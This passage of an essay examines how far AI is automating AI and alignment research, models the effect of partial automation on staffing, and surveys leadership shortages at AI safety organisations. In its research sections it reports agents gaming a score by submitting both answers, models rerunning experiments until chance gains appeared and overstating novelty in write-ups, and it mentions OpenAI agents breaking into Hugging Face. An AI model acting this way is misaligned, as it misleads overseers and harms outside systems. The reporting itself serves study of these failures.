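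Outsiders have since also concluded that AI is speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on inside access, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's conclusions that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times) and that most of the acceleration was probably due to AI. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues from the assessment that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

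So capabilities research may be able to double in speed while people still choose most of the goals. That fits the premise that AI takes over execution first. But the estimate is for capabilities research, so it can't show whether safety research has sped up as much.

### Safety problems with a score

AI agents have done whole projects in alignment research when the problem came with a score. In April 2026 Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, set agents to work on how to train a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. People may one day face a similar problem in supervising AI that is more capable than they are. The score was the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

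(new method − weak teacher) / (training on correct answers − weak teacher)

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine Claude agents worked in parallel for five days and recovered 97%, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents proposed the ideas themselves, and some succeeded in directions the researchers had expected to fail.

The result was weaker outside the original setting. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding data, but a second method failed on coding. When the team tried one of the top ideas on a production model, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise. The agents also cheated in ways the researchers had not foreseen. For example, they learned the right answer to a question by submitting both possible answers and seeing which one raised the score.

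In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents tried to correct ten faults in AI models, including deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to bypass safeguards. Teams of five agents proposed methods for retraining a small model, tried each for about half an hour on one chip, and read one another's results. The smallest improvement was for flattery, where the best method closed 26% of the gap to a perfect score, and the largest was for exploiting flaws in a goal, at 96%. The improvements carried over to tests the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger.

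The team also paid 28 researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, to propose methods for seven of the ten faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favoured the agents, because each person had up to eight hours and could not revise an idea after seeing how it did, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But an agent costs about $4 an hour and a researcher costs $150, so a real organisation could also afford to give agents many more attempts than people.

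It is harder to say whether the agents needed human direction. Wen and colleagues found that agents did much better when each started from a different, rather vague research direction. Otherwise, they all converged on a few ideas. Chen and colleagues gave agents specific ideas from experienced researchers and found no benefit, even when five agents received five different ideas. Their agents ran on a newer model and began with a shared literature review, so perhaps they needed less help. Specific ideas may also be less useful than broad directions.

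In both experiments, people had already done much of the directing by choosing the problem and how to score it. Chen and colleagues note that agents have nothing to work towards when a fault is too new or too rare for anyone to have built a benchmark for it. Another version of their paper has a narrower and more accurate title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026).

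Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and carrying out ideas to designing evaluations. AI seems to be bad at designing them. For Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI. METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which is close to what Carlsmith means by conceptual research.

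### Research without a score

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) is the most direct test of whether AI can do open-ended research. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, so it couldn't look up the findings. The agent had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed its work as they would a conference submission.

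The agent did all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent's ideas were not the main problem, since it proposed directions much like those of the original authors. But it dismissed them after trying them on small or artificial datasets, and presented the weak negative results as findings. It gave up its most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. Both runs ended with more than half the model budget unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, and the agent responded by adding caveats.

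Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew AI had written the submissions. Members of the team are also known for doubting forecasts of explosive AI progress, as they acknowledge in their summary, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. When they repeated one of the two trials with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, they saw nearly all the same failures.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a scored test that still requires a new idea. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of chip time to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% on a generous reading that ignores how much Sol's method slowed training. Fable 5 made no real improvement.

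Both models reran nearly identical experiments until they got a better number by chance, and they overstated the novelty of their methods in their write-ups. Someone who trusted the write-ups would have thought the project had succeeded. So a manager has to compare each write-up with the data, though this takes only hours.

Epoch's test also shows that AI has not fully taken over execution, since two models struggled for reasons other than an outright lack of ideas. GPT-6 Astra, a later model, seemed to have memorised the paper describing the human method. It scored higher than the other models but still fell short of the original result. Fable 5.1 tried to reproduce the method but gave up after several failed experiments.

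### The theorems

Mathematics provides the best evidence that difficult intellectual work can be automated. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. A month earlier OpenAI had released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns the limits of approximate solutions to hard problems. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on that conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction. It is therefore no longer reasonable to argue that AI will leave people the work that needs deep or original ideas.

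Proofs are unusual, though, because a computer can check them. The proof checker Lean can verify both of these line by line. Carlsmith had already counted mathematical proof as checkable work, as had Bowkis and colleagues, so the theorems don't contradict their accounts.

They do count against Africa's guess that mathematics would lag, which was based on benchmark scores. In March, those scores were about the same for scoped mathematics as for open-ended engineering. Africa could have made a better forecast from the five properties, since a stated conjecture is perfectly specified and a formal proof is easy to check.

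This suggests that AI will take over some parts of alignment theory much sooner than others. In research on debate, two AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a judge, and a theorist might want to prove that the honest side wins under certain assumptions. AI may soon find such proofs routinely, but a proof checker can't establish whether the assumptions hold for real models or whether winning a debate is a good enough sign of honesty. The low score for alignment theory in the forecast of tenfold speed-ups therefore looks wrong for proving theorems but plausible for deciding which theorems matter.

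Relying on this order is riskier if the skills AI learns in one kind of research carry over to others. A computer can check a finished proof, but anyone searching for one must decide much earlier which approaches deserve more effort. This judgment resembles research taste, the ability to tell in advance which questions and methods will produce useful results. If models learned it in mathematics, they might soon apply it to experiments and strategy.

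There is little sign of this so far. Even the newest models fell short in Hong's November trial of Epoch's work. But Kirgis and colleagues ran their trials before the autumn's proofs, with models that are no longer the best, and nobody has published a repeat with the newest ones.

Easier ways to check research could also change the order, even if AI's taste did not improve. Africa thinks the biggest boost to formalisation and strategic judgment would come from new ways to check claims about alignment, such as tools that quickly turn a formal definition into predictions that experiments can test. Chen and colleagues suggest software that would build a benchmark from a few examples of a new fault. Either tool would let agents work on problems that now depend on human judgment, and would bring the end date closer even without better models.

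## When partial automation raises or lowers the need for people

An organisation that hands its coding and routine experiments to AI might need fewer researchers because each gets more done, or more researchers because research has become cheaper and funders want to buy more of it. For work that divides neatly into separate tasks, two short formulas are enough to determine which effect is larger.

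### How much more one person can do

Suppose a share s of someone's working time goes on tasks that AI makes k times as fast. Work that used to take one hour now takes 1 − s hours for the part AI doesn't touch and s/k hours for the rest, so output per person rises by a factor of

A = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, and use it to work out how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster.

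Suppose a researcher spends 60% of the time on execution and 40% on directing. If AI makes execution ten times as fast, a project that took 100 hours takes 40 + 6 = 46, and A is about 2.2. Directing still takes 40 hours, so it grows from 40% of the job to about 87%. Faster AI hardly helps after that, because even if execution took no time, the researcher would be only 2.5 times as productive as before.

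The k in the formula is calculated from the researcher's time, not the AI's. An agent might write a scoring script in two minutes, but if the researcher needs half an hour to explain the task and check the result, and would have needed five hours to write the script alone, k is 10. Making the agent faster wouldn't change k, but making it more trustworthy would raise k because the researcher could spend less time checking its work.

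### How much more work people buy

Whether the researcher's employer then needs more staff or fewer depends on how strongly the amount of work people buy responds to its cost. Economists call this the elasticity of demand, written η. When the cost falls by 1%, people buy about η% more. Suppose that wages stay the same and AI costs nothing. The cost of a project then falls by a factor of A, buyers want A^η times as many projects, and each member of staff completes A times as many. The number of staff therefore changes by a factor of

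A^η / A = A^(η − 1)

The table applies this to the example above, with every figure as a multiple of its level before AI.

| η | Staff | Projects, and hours of directing | Human hours of execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 1.47 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.17 | 0.22 |
| 1.5 | 1.47 | 3.21 | 0.32 |

*The skills AI will make more valuable (and how to learn them)* (Todd, 2025) gives everyday examples of demand that responds weakly and strongly to price. Someone who files one tax return a year will still file one if AI halves the price, so η is close to zero. When Uber made taxis cheaper and more convenient, some people took so many more rides that they spent more on taxis than before, which means an η above 1. AI safety probably has work of both kinds. If a rule requires one risk assessment for each new model, cheaper assessments won't lead to more of them. But there are many open research questions,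 and a funder who can get answers for half the price might pay for more than twice as many.

The hours spent directing rise in every row, even the one where a third of the staff lose their jobs. This supports the premise that cheap AI labour raises the need for people who direct, but only if each project needs as much directing as before.

A fixed grant budget behaves like η = 1. If a nonprofit receives $1 million a year and a researcher costs $200,000, it employs five people whether they finish two projects a year or four. But the grant also has to pay for the AI. If each researcher uses $50,000 of AI a year, the nonprofit can afford only four people. Those four still do about 74% more work than five did without AI, since each is 2.17 times as productive.

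More generally, if the cost of employing one person, including the AI they use, is multiplied by c, the number of staff is multiplied by A^(η − 1) / c^η. In the nonprofit's case, c is 1.25, so with η at 1.5, staff would grow by about 5% instead of 47%. A rise in salaries would have the same effect.

### Radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that "people should stop training radiologists now", because AI would do the job better within five to ten years. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* contrasts that forecast with an official projection that employment in American radiology will grow 5% from 2024 to 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations. The economist Christoph Herpfer told Fortune (2026) that the number of active radiologists in the United States had grown about 10% in ten years and that there was still a huge shortage. Hinton has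 since said that he was talking only about image analysis.

A common explanation is that radiologists spend only a third of their time reading images. *Radiologists spend only a third of their time reading images* (Yee, 2013) reports the small study behind this figure. An observer followed 14 radiologists at three hospitals around Vancouver in autumn 2012 and found that they spent 36.4% of their time interpreting images. With s at 0.364, even instant image reading would make a radiologist only 57% more productive.

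Langlotz (2025), in *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce*, averaged the Vancouver results with those of a study of a neuroradiology fellow and found that performing and interpreting studies took 66.7% of the time. This category is broader because it includes procedures. If AI could do all of this work instantly, radiologists would be three times as productive, so the estimated gain depends heavily on what counts as "reading images".

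Radiology has come nowhere near either limit. Langlotz expects the detection and triage tools now on the market to have only a minimal effect on workload. So the past decade is weak evidence about what happens when AI speeds up a third of a job, because AI mostly hasn't done that in radiology yet.

Langlotz projects that AI could cut the hours radiologists work by 33% over five years, with a range of 14% to 49%. Most of the saving would come from AI that drafts reports and AI that sets aside normal scans nobody needs to read. Many of the inputs are Langlotz's own estimates. Langlotz concludes that growth in imaging would probably more than offset the cut, but the study's figures show the two effects to be nearly equal. The number of CT, MRI and similar scans nearly doubled in the past decade, or grew about 41% every five years. If all imaging grew that fast, radiologists would need to work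 1.41 × 0.67 = 0.95 times their current hours, a fall of 5%. However, Langlotz considers the projected saving near the top of the likely range, since few hospitals will adopt every tool.

Scans have become more common largely because Americans are older and more of them have health insurance, not because AI made scans cheap. The headcount formula so needs another factor, D, for growth in demand unrelated to AI's effect on costs. The number of staff is then multiplied by D × A^(η − 1). In AI safety, the billions of dollars that philanthropists hope to spend would be part of D.

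Insurance rules also help protect radiologists from being replaced by AI. According to *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs*, American insurers base payment roughly on the labour that goes into seeing a patient. In a sample of ten AI products, only one had its own billing code, and providers could bill for it only in combination with human labour. Some malpractice insurers also refuse to cover mistakes by AI. A safety nonprofit doesn't need an insurer's approval to replace a researcher with AI.

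### Bank tellers

Bank tellers are the usual example of a job that survived one wave of automation but not the next. Cash machines cut the number of tellers per branch from 21 to 13, according to Todd. Branches became much cheaper to run, so banks opened many more of them, and the total number of tellers rose for two decades. Tellers spent less time counting money and more time talking to customers.

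This sounds like a case of η above 1, but cheaper branches may not fully explain it. If Todd's averages held at every bank, the number of branches would have had to grow by more than 62% for the total number of tellers to rise. In 1994 Congress also made it much easier for banks to open branches in other states, so some of the new branches might have opened even if cash machines hadn't existed.

Online banking had a different effect because it removed most customers' reason to visit a branch. Tellers' skill with customers was no use once those customers stopped coming in, and teller employment is now falling. A safety organisation could likewise lose its work even if AI never learns to do its managers' jobs. For example, AI companies might stop commissioning outside tests of their models if an automated service gave them the same results.

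Todd also describes how employment in Britain's textile industry rose sharply as machines took over much of the work, but fell several generations later. A likely reason is that people bought far more cloth when it first became cheap, but eventually had enough. An η above 1 may therefore not last.

### Code written and software released

Evidence from programmers suggests that, contrary to what Amdahl's law assumes, people don't move the time they save to whatever still needs doing, or at least not quickly.

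*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matches each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. Autocomplete raised the number of commits (saved sets of code changes) by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. But the number of projects rose by only 50%, and releases by 30%.

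Comparing 180% with 30% slightly exaggerates the gap. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, because those agents cannot release software. The fair comparison is between 140% and 30%, still a big difference.

If developers had moved all the time they saved to other work, Amdahl's law would explain the 30% only if coding had been about 23% of the work behind a release. The other possibility is that they carried on much as before, with more code waiting for review. Demirer and colleagues' model is closer to this second case, because it holds human effort at the later stages fixed. Suppose AI makes the first of two stages infinitely productive. Final output then rises by a factor of

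(1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1))

where θ is the percentage by which final output initially rises when the first stage produces 1% more, and σ is how easily extra output from that stage can make up for a lack of human effort later. The researchers estimate that σ is 0.25, which means not easily. If θ is 0.6, to match the 60% in the earlier example, final output rises by only 36%. Amdahl's law gives 150%, and much of the difference comes from letting people move to the work that remains.

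A safety organisation that buys AI tools and leaves everyone in their old roles should therefore expect much less than the first formula predicts. Eastwood reports that Demirer advises making teams smaller, then either moving people to the later stages or running more teams. Running more teams would also require more leaders.

Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in four large app marketplaces, but no increase in the total use of new apps during their first three months. Either the additional apps were poor or people had trouble finding them, and the data aren't enough to tell which. A safety group could likewise publish twice as many reports without any more officials or engineers reading them.

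The study mostly covers public code, and software is the field where AI is most advanced. The gains at the first stage would probably be smaller in other fields, such as policy work.

### Tasks that depend on one another

Both formulas treat a job as separate tasks, so doing one badly doesn't affect the others. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, instead model jobs in which the quality of each task multiplies the quality of the rest. The name comes from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In their model, AI does some tasks at a fixed quality, and the worker uses the time saved to do the remaining tasks better.

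The economist Alex Imas works through the mathematics in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*. The same mathematics can be applied to a project with five equally long steps, three of which AI takes over. The researcher then has 2.5 times as long for each of the other two. The model assumes that quality on a step is proportional to the time spent on it, and it multiplies the qualities of the steps to get the project's value. If AI matches the researcher's old quality on its three steps, the value of the project rises by a factor of 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25. If AI is only 54% as good, the gains and losses cancel out. At 40%, the project is worth 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 6.25 = 0.4 times what it was, although Amdahl's law would predict up to 2.5 times the output.

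The figure of 6.25 is too high, since few people interpret a result 2.5 times as well when they have 2.5 times as long. But the warning about quality does apply to safety research, where an error in the scoring script can invalidate all the work that follows.

Gans and Goldfarb also conclude that indices of how "exposed" jobs are to AI overstate how many people AI will displace. These indices add up the tasks that AI can do but leave out how much more valuable the remaining tasks become.

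The order of the tasks matters too. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work (2026)*, the benefit of automating a step depends on whether AI can also do the steps next to it. Suppose the researcher's 60 hours of execution form one block, and handing over a block and checking the result takes two hours. The project then takes 42 hours instead of 100. If the same 60 hours come in ten pieces with decisions in between, there are ten handovers and the project takes 60 hours. The gains can therefore stay small for a long time and then jump once AI is good enough to do a whole sequence of steps. An organisation that estimated its shift date from AI's gradual improvement at single tasks might get the date wrong.

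### The last few per cent

If AI does its share of the work instantly, Amdahl's law reduces to A = 1/(1 − s). Automating 90% of a job then makes a person 10 times as productive, and automating 99% makes them 100 times as productive. With η = 1, a team of five would still need five people at 99% automation, each directing 100 times as much work, but would need nobody at 100%. Todd makes the same point about the whole economy, using a model from Epoch AI. Under its default assumptions, wages rise about tenfold, then plunge in the late 2030s as the last human bottlenecks disappear. If people remain necessary for just 1% of tasks, wages keep rising indefinitely.

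That 1% keeps people employed only if demand is strong enough. With η = 0.5, a hundredfold gain in productivity leaves work for a tenth of the original staff. The effect also depends on which tasks make up the 1%. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) argues that automation raises the value of the remaining work when it removes a job's easier tasks, and lowers it when it removes the harder ones.

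*Beyond Job Displacement* compares two kinds of clerk whose routine tasks were taken over by computers. Accounting clerks lost the filing and arithmetic but kept the difficult reconciliations, and their wages rose by 39% while their numbers fell by 32%. Inventory clerks lost the complicated tracking and pricing but kept the counting and stocking. Their wages fell by 13%, but their numbers rose by 175% because many more people could now do the job. Across 303 occupations from 1980 to 2018, a rise of one standard deviation in the expertise a job required was associated with an 18% rise in wages.

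So wages change, though the headcount formula assumes they stay fixed. If AI takes over executing research and leaves people to direct it, safety researchers' jobs should become more like those of the accounting clerks. With a fixed budget, an 18% rise in the cost of each person would mean 15% fewer staff. This could later reverse if AI learned to choose research questions and interpret results, and people only signed the reports. Many more people could then do the remaining work, and experienced leaders would lose their advantage.

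There might always be some demand for a human who answers for the result. Todd lists legal liability and distrust of AI's strange mistakes among the reasons to keep a person involved, but doubts that people will always act on such preferences when AI is much cheaper. For example, most couples would prefer live musicians at their wedding, but most play a recording.

Employers also have more reason to automate the last task than the first. Imas gives the example of a firm that could automate one of a worker's tasks for $10 million. The firm would still have to pay the worker's salary if 19 other tasks remained, but would save the whole salary if this task were the only one left. A commenter on the essay described the model's implication for white-collar workers as "you will be more and more valuable - until suddenly, you're not". If that is right, a safety organisation's need for managers could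 keep growing until shortly before its end date, and difficulty in hiring them would not mean that the end date was far away.

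## Which leadership roles are hard to fill today, and why

Many people who run AI safety organisations report trouble finding managers and executives. The organisations are growing fast, governments increasingly want outsiders to audit AI companies, and few candidates have both management experience and knowledge of the field. AI itself has contributed little to the difficulty so far. Nobody has published a count of unfilled leadership posts or measured how long it takes to fill one, so the premise that leaders are slow to find and train rests mostly on reports from the people who hire them.

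### What the jobs involve

The founder of the five-person testing nonprofit noticed that nobody was testing whether models deliberately underperform, persuaded a funder to pay for the work, and hired the other four staff. With so few people, the founder could also manage everyone and approve every expense. If the nonprofit grows to forty, other people will have to take over most of these two tasks.

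A chief operating officer would decide who reports to whom, how much each job pays and how the organisation hires. In a smaller group, this person might also run an event, though other staff or consultants would almost always handle payroll and tax. An expert told 80,000 Hours that the job often resembles a strategy consultant's, except that the chief operating officer stays to carry out the advice.

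A chief of staff might sit in on most of the founder's meetings and manage the founder's inbox, or take charge of one area, such as communications. Either way, the chief of staff has to learn the founder's thinking well enough to act without asking.

Research managers agree on goals with researchers, keep projects on schedule, review drafts and introduce people who should be working together. Former project managers and executive coaches can do this well, according to 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety*, which reports the views of Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of the research training programme MATS. Programme managers propose what a programme such as a fellowship or workshop is for, decide how to tell whether it worked, and run it.

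Some of these jobs don't require knowledge of AI safety. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* separates "hard ops", such as finance and law, from "soft ops", such as managing programmes and recruiting. Organisations can usually hire an accountant from any industry. But someone who runs a fellowship has to judge which applicants and mentors are promising, so employers usually want a person who already knows the field.

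### What employers report

In 2025, 80,000 Hours surveyed 38 people who run leading organisations in the field. Its *Survey results* lists four kinds of people these organisations struggle to hire: potential chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI. Only the first is clearly a leadership role. The summary doesn't give the number of respondents who named each one, so any of them might have been named by only a handful of people.

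The later career review from 80,000 Hours makes a stronger claim, citing two surveys in which organisations had most trouble filling senior management and operations posts, such as heads of operations, chiefs of staff and experienced managers of people or programmes. 80,000 Hours ran one survey and a grantmaker ran the other. The review does not publish the questions or results of either. The 80,000 Hours survey is presumably the one of 38 leaders, in which case the two publications rely partly on the same evidence.

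Kidd also said research managers, executives and founders were scarce. Kidd thought people who had managed and grown a team of 30 or more could make a big difference even with little experience of AI. This is one person's view, though Kidd sees a lot of the technical field through MATS.

Not every organisation has this problem. In 2026, two professionals trying to enter the field approached some 20 organisations to ask about their hiring, and initially got seven interviews and one written reply. One participant, who matches candidates with employers, said that about half of the roles were in operations or something close to it. But a leader of a small, established research organisation said that hiring such people was not one of its main difficulties, and that it had recently filled an operations post through a personal recommendation. The shortage may be worst at organisations that are growing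 fast or have few contacts.

Zurek's review, the most thorough search for evidence, found no systematic data on leaders or founders. Zurek had heard of a few organisations that spent a long time looking for a leader, and believed that leaders were probably scarce because senior staff of every kind were. The case for a shortage of founders was weaker still. No incubator seemed to have published anything about a lack of promising founders, and there may be plenty of them but too little support for them.

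A 2024 survey ranked leadership and strategy as the most valuable skills to recruit for, but it covered the whole effective altruism movement, which also works on causes such as global health. Zurek had been in AI safety for only four months and warned that the review relied heavily on a few prolific sources, particularly Kidd and MATS. Some of the apparent agreement between publications may therefore come from the same few people.

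### Job adverts and training places

Job adverts are evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the shortage. One analyst studied 3,654 AI safety and security postings that appeared on the 80,000 Hours job board between March 2023 and March 2026, and counted 349 leadership roles at 142 organisations, just under 10% of the total. The board's staff had tagged each posting with the main skills it required. Of the leadership roles, 52% were tagged with management, 36% with operations, 34% with policy and 27% with strategy. Only 9% were tagged with research, compared with 43% of all postings.

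This suggests that organisations don't mainly want their best researchers to become leaders, although jobs without the tag may still require some technical knowledge. The data don't record how long each post stayed open, so we can't tell from them whether leadership posts are hard to fill. The count also identified leaders by words in the job title, such as "chief", "head" and "director", so it would miss most research managers and programme managers. It also leaves out the many senior posts that organisations fill without advertising.

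The field trains far more people for research than for all other roles. About 20 research fellowships are expected to produce 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026. The organisers of one new training programme counted only seven fellowships for other roles, which should produce about 300 people. Research fellows would make up nearly 90% of the total, but only 43% of the job postings asked for research skills.

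That comparison exaggerates the mismatch. Nearly 400 of the postings without a research tag listed software engineering, which many technical fellows can do, and some fellows later move into management. But the 300 other places cover a wide range of jobs, and the organisers estimated that existing programmes led to only 5 to 10 general fieldbuilding hires a year. The many junior researchers also need experienced supervisors, who are scarce too.

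The same organisers reported that a research vacancy often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while a non-research vacancy often attracts only zero to five, despite hundreds of applications. They based these figures on their own experience and on anecdotes from organisations they know. They were announcing the Generator Residency, a programme that trains people for non-research vacancies.

### Money and growth

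The first cause of demand is the tens of billions of dollars that philanthropists hope to spend, some of which may come from shareholders in AI companies. In spring 2026, Zurek cited a prediction market that gave Anthropic an 84% chance of going public by the end of March 2027, and expected a listing to bring in much more money than the field was ready to manage. The company has since gone public, as Newsroom America noted in November. Shareholders may take years to sell their shares and choose what to fund, so most of the effect on hiring is probably still to come.

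Growth needs managers whether the money goes to existing organisations or new ones. Suppose every manager in an organisation has m people reporting to them. Everyone except the head reports to somebody, so an organisation with N staff needs about

(N − 1) / m

managers, including the head. 80,000 Hours knows of a nonprofit that plans to grow from about 40 staff to about 80 in a year. If m is 6, it needs to go from about 6 or 7 managers to about 13. A funder could instead pay for eight new groups of five people, but they would need eight heads. Either way, 40 more staff require seven or eight more people who can lead.

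An organisation that doubles in a year also can't fill all these posts with long-serving staff. Half its staff will have joined within the past year, and the other half have to train them while taking on management jobs.

### Experience and knowledge of the field

Employers want candidates who have leadership experience and understand AI safety. According to Zurek, most available candidates are either committed juniors or experienced people with no particular commitment to the field. If 300 people apply, 10% have managed a team and 10% know the field well, only 3 should have both qualities, assuming the two are independent. In practice the number could be lower, because people with long careers and families have had less time to take courses and attend conferences on AI safety.

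The second requirement matters for practical decisions as well as culture. A chief operating officer may have to write a budget that accounts for how soon AI might change the organisation's work, or decide which AI companies it can accept help from. Someone who doesn't understand why the organisation exists could manage its staff well and still make these decisions badly. Feedback on such decisions is slow, as it often is when directing work, so the organisation might not notice the mistakes for a long time.

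Experienced managers also find it hard to demonstrate their judgment. A researcher can send an employer a paper, but a manager's best decisions are usually confidential or made jointly with others. Organisations therefore rely on recommendations, which favours people who are already in the field.

Even people who could do these jobs often don't want them. In most companies and political parties, people compete to become leaders because it brings more money and status. Zurek thinks that AI safety rewards researchers at least as well as leaders, who take on more risk. Founders face another obstacle because incubators and funders look for credibility that people mostly gain through research. One expert told 80,000 Hours that good programme managers are much harder to find than researchers because fewer people are interested in the job. Better pay or higher status might therefore attract more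 candidates without any new training.

### Laws and incidents

Governments have also begun to create demand for AI safety staff. On 3 December 2026, the Trump administration's AI task force met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post). According to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026), each company has until 31 December to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and to hire an outside auditor to do the same. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports further deadlines in January for control standards and board reviews.

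The immediate effect on the number of leaders may be small. Some of the six companies already have safety teams, and one auditor could work for several of them. The agreement is also nonbinding, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Faisal notes that it sets no penalties for missing the date.

State laws could have a larger and more lasting effect. The most demanding proposal covered in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) is a Massachusetts bill that would require a compliance audit every year and an independent evaluation of catastrophic risks roughly every four months. If it applied to the same six companies, auditors would have to produce at least 24 reports a year. Illinois passed a less demanding law in July, under which companies are assessed against their own promises.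 The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would require auditors to judge whether the largest developers' precautions are good enough, but it is unlikely to pass in this Congress.

Irwin concludes that too few people have the right skills for a regime as strong as the Massachusetts one, and that training them may take longer than many expect. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Irwin that very few people can answer the technical questions and related ones about how companies govern themselves. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that designs standards for audits, thought the problem was serious but could be overcome. Two members of Congress are working on a bill that would have the government do some of the auditing until there were enough independent auditors.

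These are shortages of auditors, and most auditors aren't executives. But someone has to decide what an audit should test, judge whether the evidence is good enough, and take responsibility for a conclusion that the company may dispute. A new auditing firm would need several people who can direct audits in this way from the start.

Incidents create work at even shorter notice. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to help investigate. METR had 35 staff at the time, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of Business Insider's August report on METR. Governments, companies and religious groups had asked it for help. Its founder, Beth Barnes, said METR could raise the money to become many times larger but couldn't find the people, and one of its researchers wanted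 the whole field to be ten times bigger.

Barnes was talking mainly about researchers, so METR's difficulties are poor evidence that managers in particular are scarce. They suggest a more general shortage of people, including leaders, who can do difficult work without much supervision.

LinkedIn reported in October 2026 that "AI safety roles" had increased by 91% in a year. This figure covers much more than the field described here. InternetUA's *Компанії різко нарощують найм фахівців із безпеки ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the increase, includes jobs such as an analyst at Anthropic who enforces its rules on child safety and a strategist at Google who works on policy for children and families. LinkedIn's announcement doesn't give the number of jobs behind the percentage. Still, the companies hiring for these roles may compete with safety nonprofits for experienced managers. Meta, for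 instance, offers a programme manager on a compliance team up to $209,000 before bonuses and shares.

### If hundreds apply, is there a shortage?

Many job seekers doubt that there is a shortage. In February 2026, Nick (2026) asked in *80,000 Hours says we need more people* why organisations that call their work urgent and neglected turn away hundreds of applicants with excellent credentials. Conor Barnes, who manages the 80,000 Hours job board, replied that many impressive applicants lack the skills and knowledge a role requires, and that organisations often lack the management capacity to take on more people.

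Nick was not persuaded. When technology companies urgently needed staff during the pandemic, they hired people who weren't a perfect fit and trained them. If safety organisations have too few managers to do the same, Nick argued, they should put money into middle management and training. He accepted that managers are scarce but blamed the organisations for not doing more about it.

The number of applications is weak evidence of whether a role is hard to fill. The average job seeker sent 22 applications a month in 2024 and 45 in May 2025, according to job-platform data cited in *LinkedIn CEO says that job seekers are sending out 30% more applications* (Burleigh, 2026). If everyone applies for twice as many jobs, each vacancy receives twice as many applications even if the number of job seekers stays the same. AI also helps applicants tailor their CVs to the advert, so more of them look qualified.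 In the interviews with safety organisations, one recruiter described candidates who couldn't discuss the experience listed on their CVs.

Yet some of the scarcity seems to come from how organisations choose candidates. One hiring manager in those interviews regularly found at least 20 candidates per round who looked ready to advance, which is hard to reconcile with the claim of zero to five. The two figures may reflect different jobs or different standards. Some employers put commitment to the mission first, while others look mainly for professional skill and assume that anyone willing to accept the salary is committed enough. A candidate could therefore be one organisation's first choice and fail another's initial screening.

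Organisations may also be bad at judging managers from other industries. Several experienced applicants met interviewers who were early in their careers or relied on questions written by AI. The interviewers preferred people who had attended the right events or used the right vocabulary, which may have excluded people who could have learned the background quickly. In the earlier example of 300 applicants, an employer willing to teach the field would have 30 candidates with management experience instead of 3.

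But small organisations have reason to be cautious, because a bad hire does far more damage in a group of ten than in a company with 50,000 staff. A strong CV also doesn't guarantee a good hire. At one organisation, candidates with impressive operational experience did surprisingly badly in a work trial, while someone with a less obvious background excelled. The best test would compare how managers hired with and without knowledge of the field perform after a year or two, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

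### If pay is the problem

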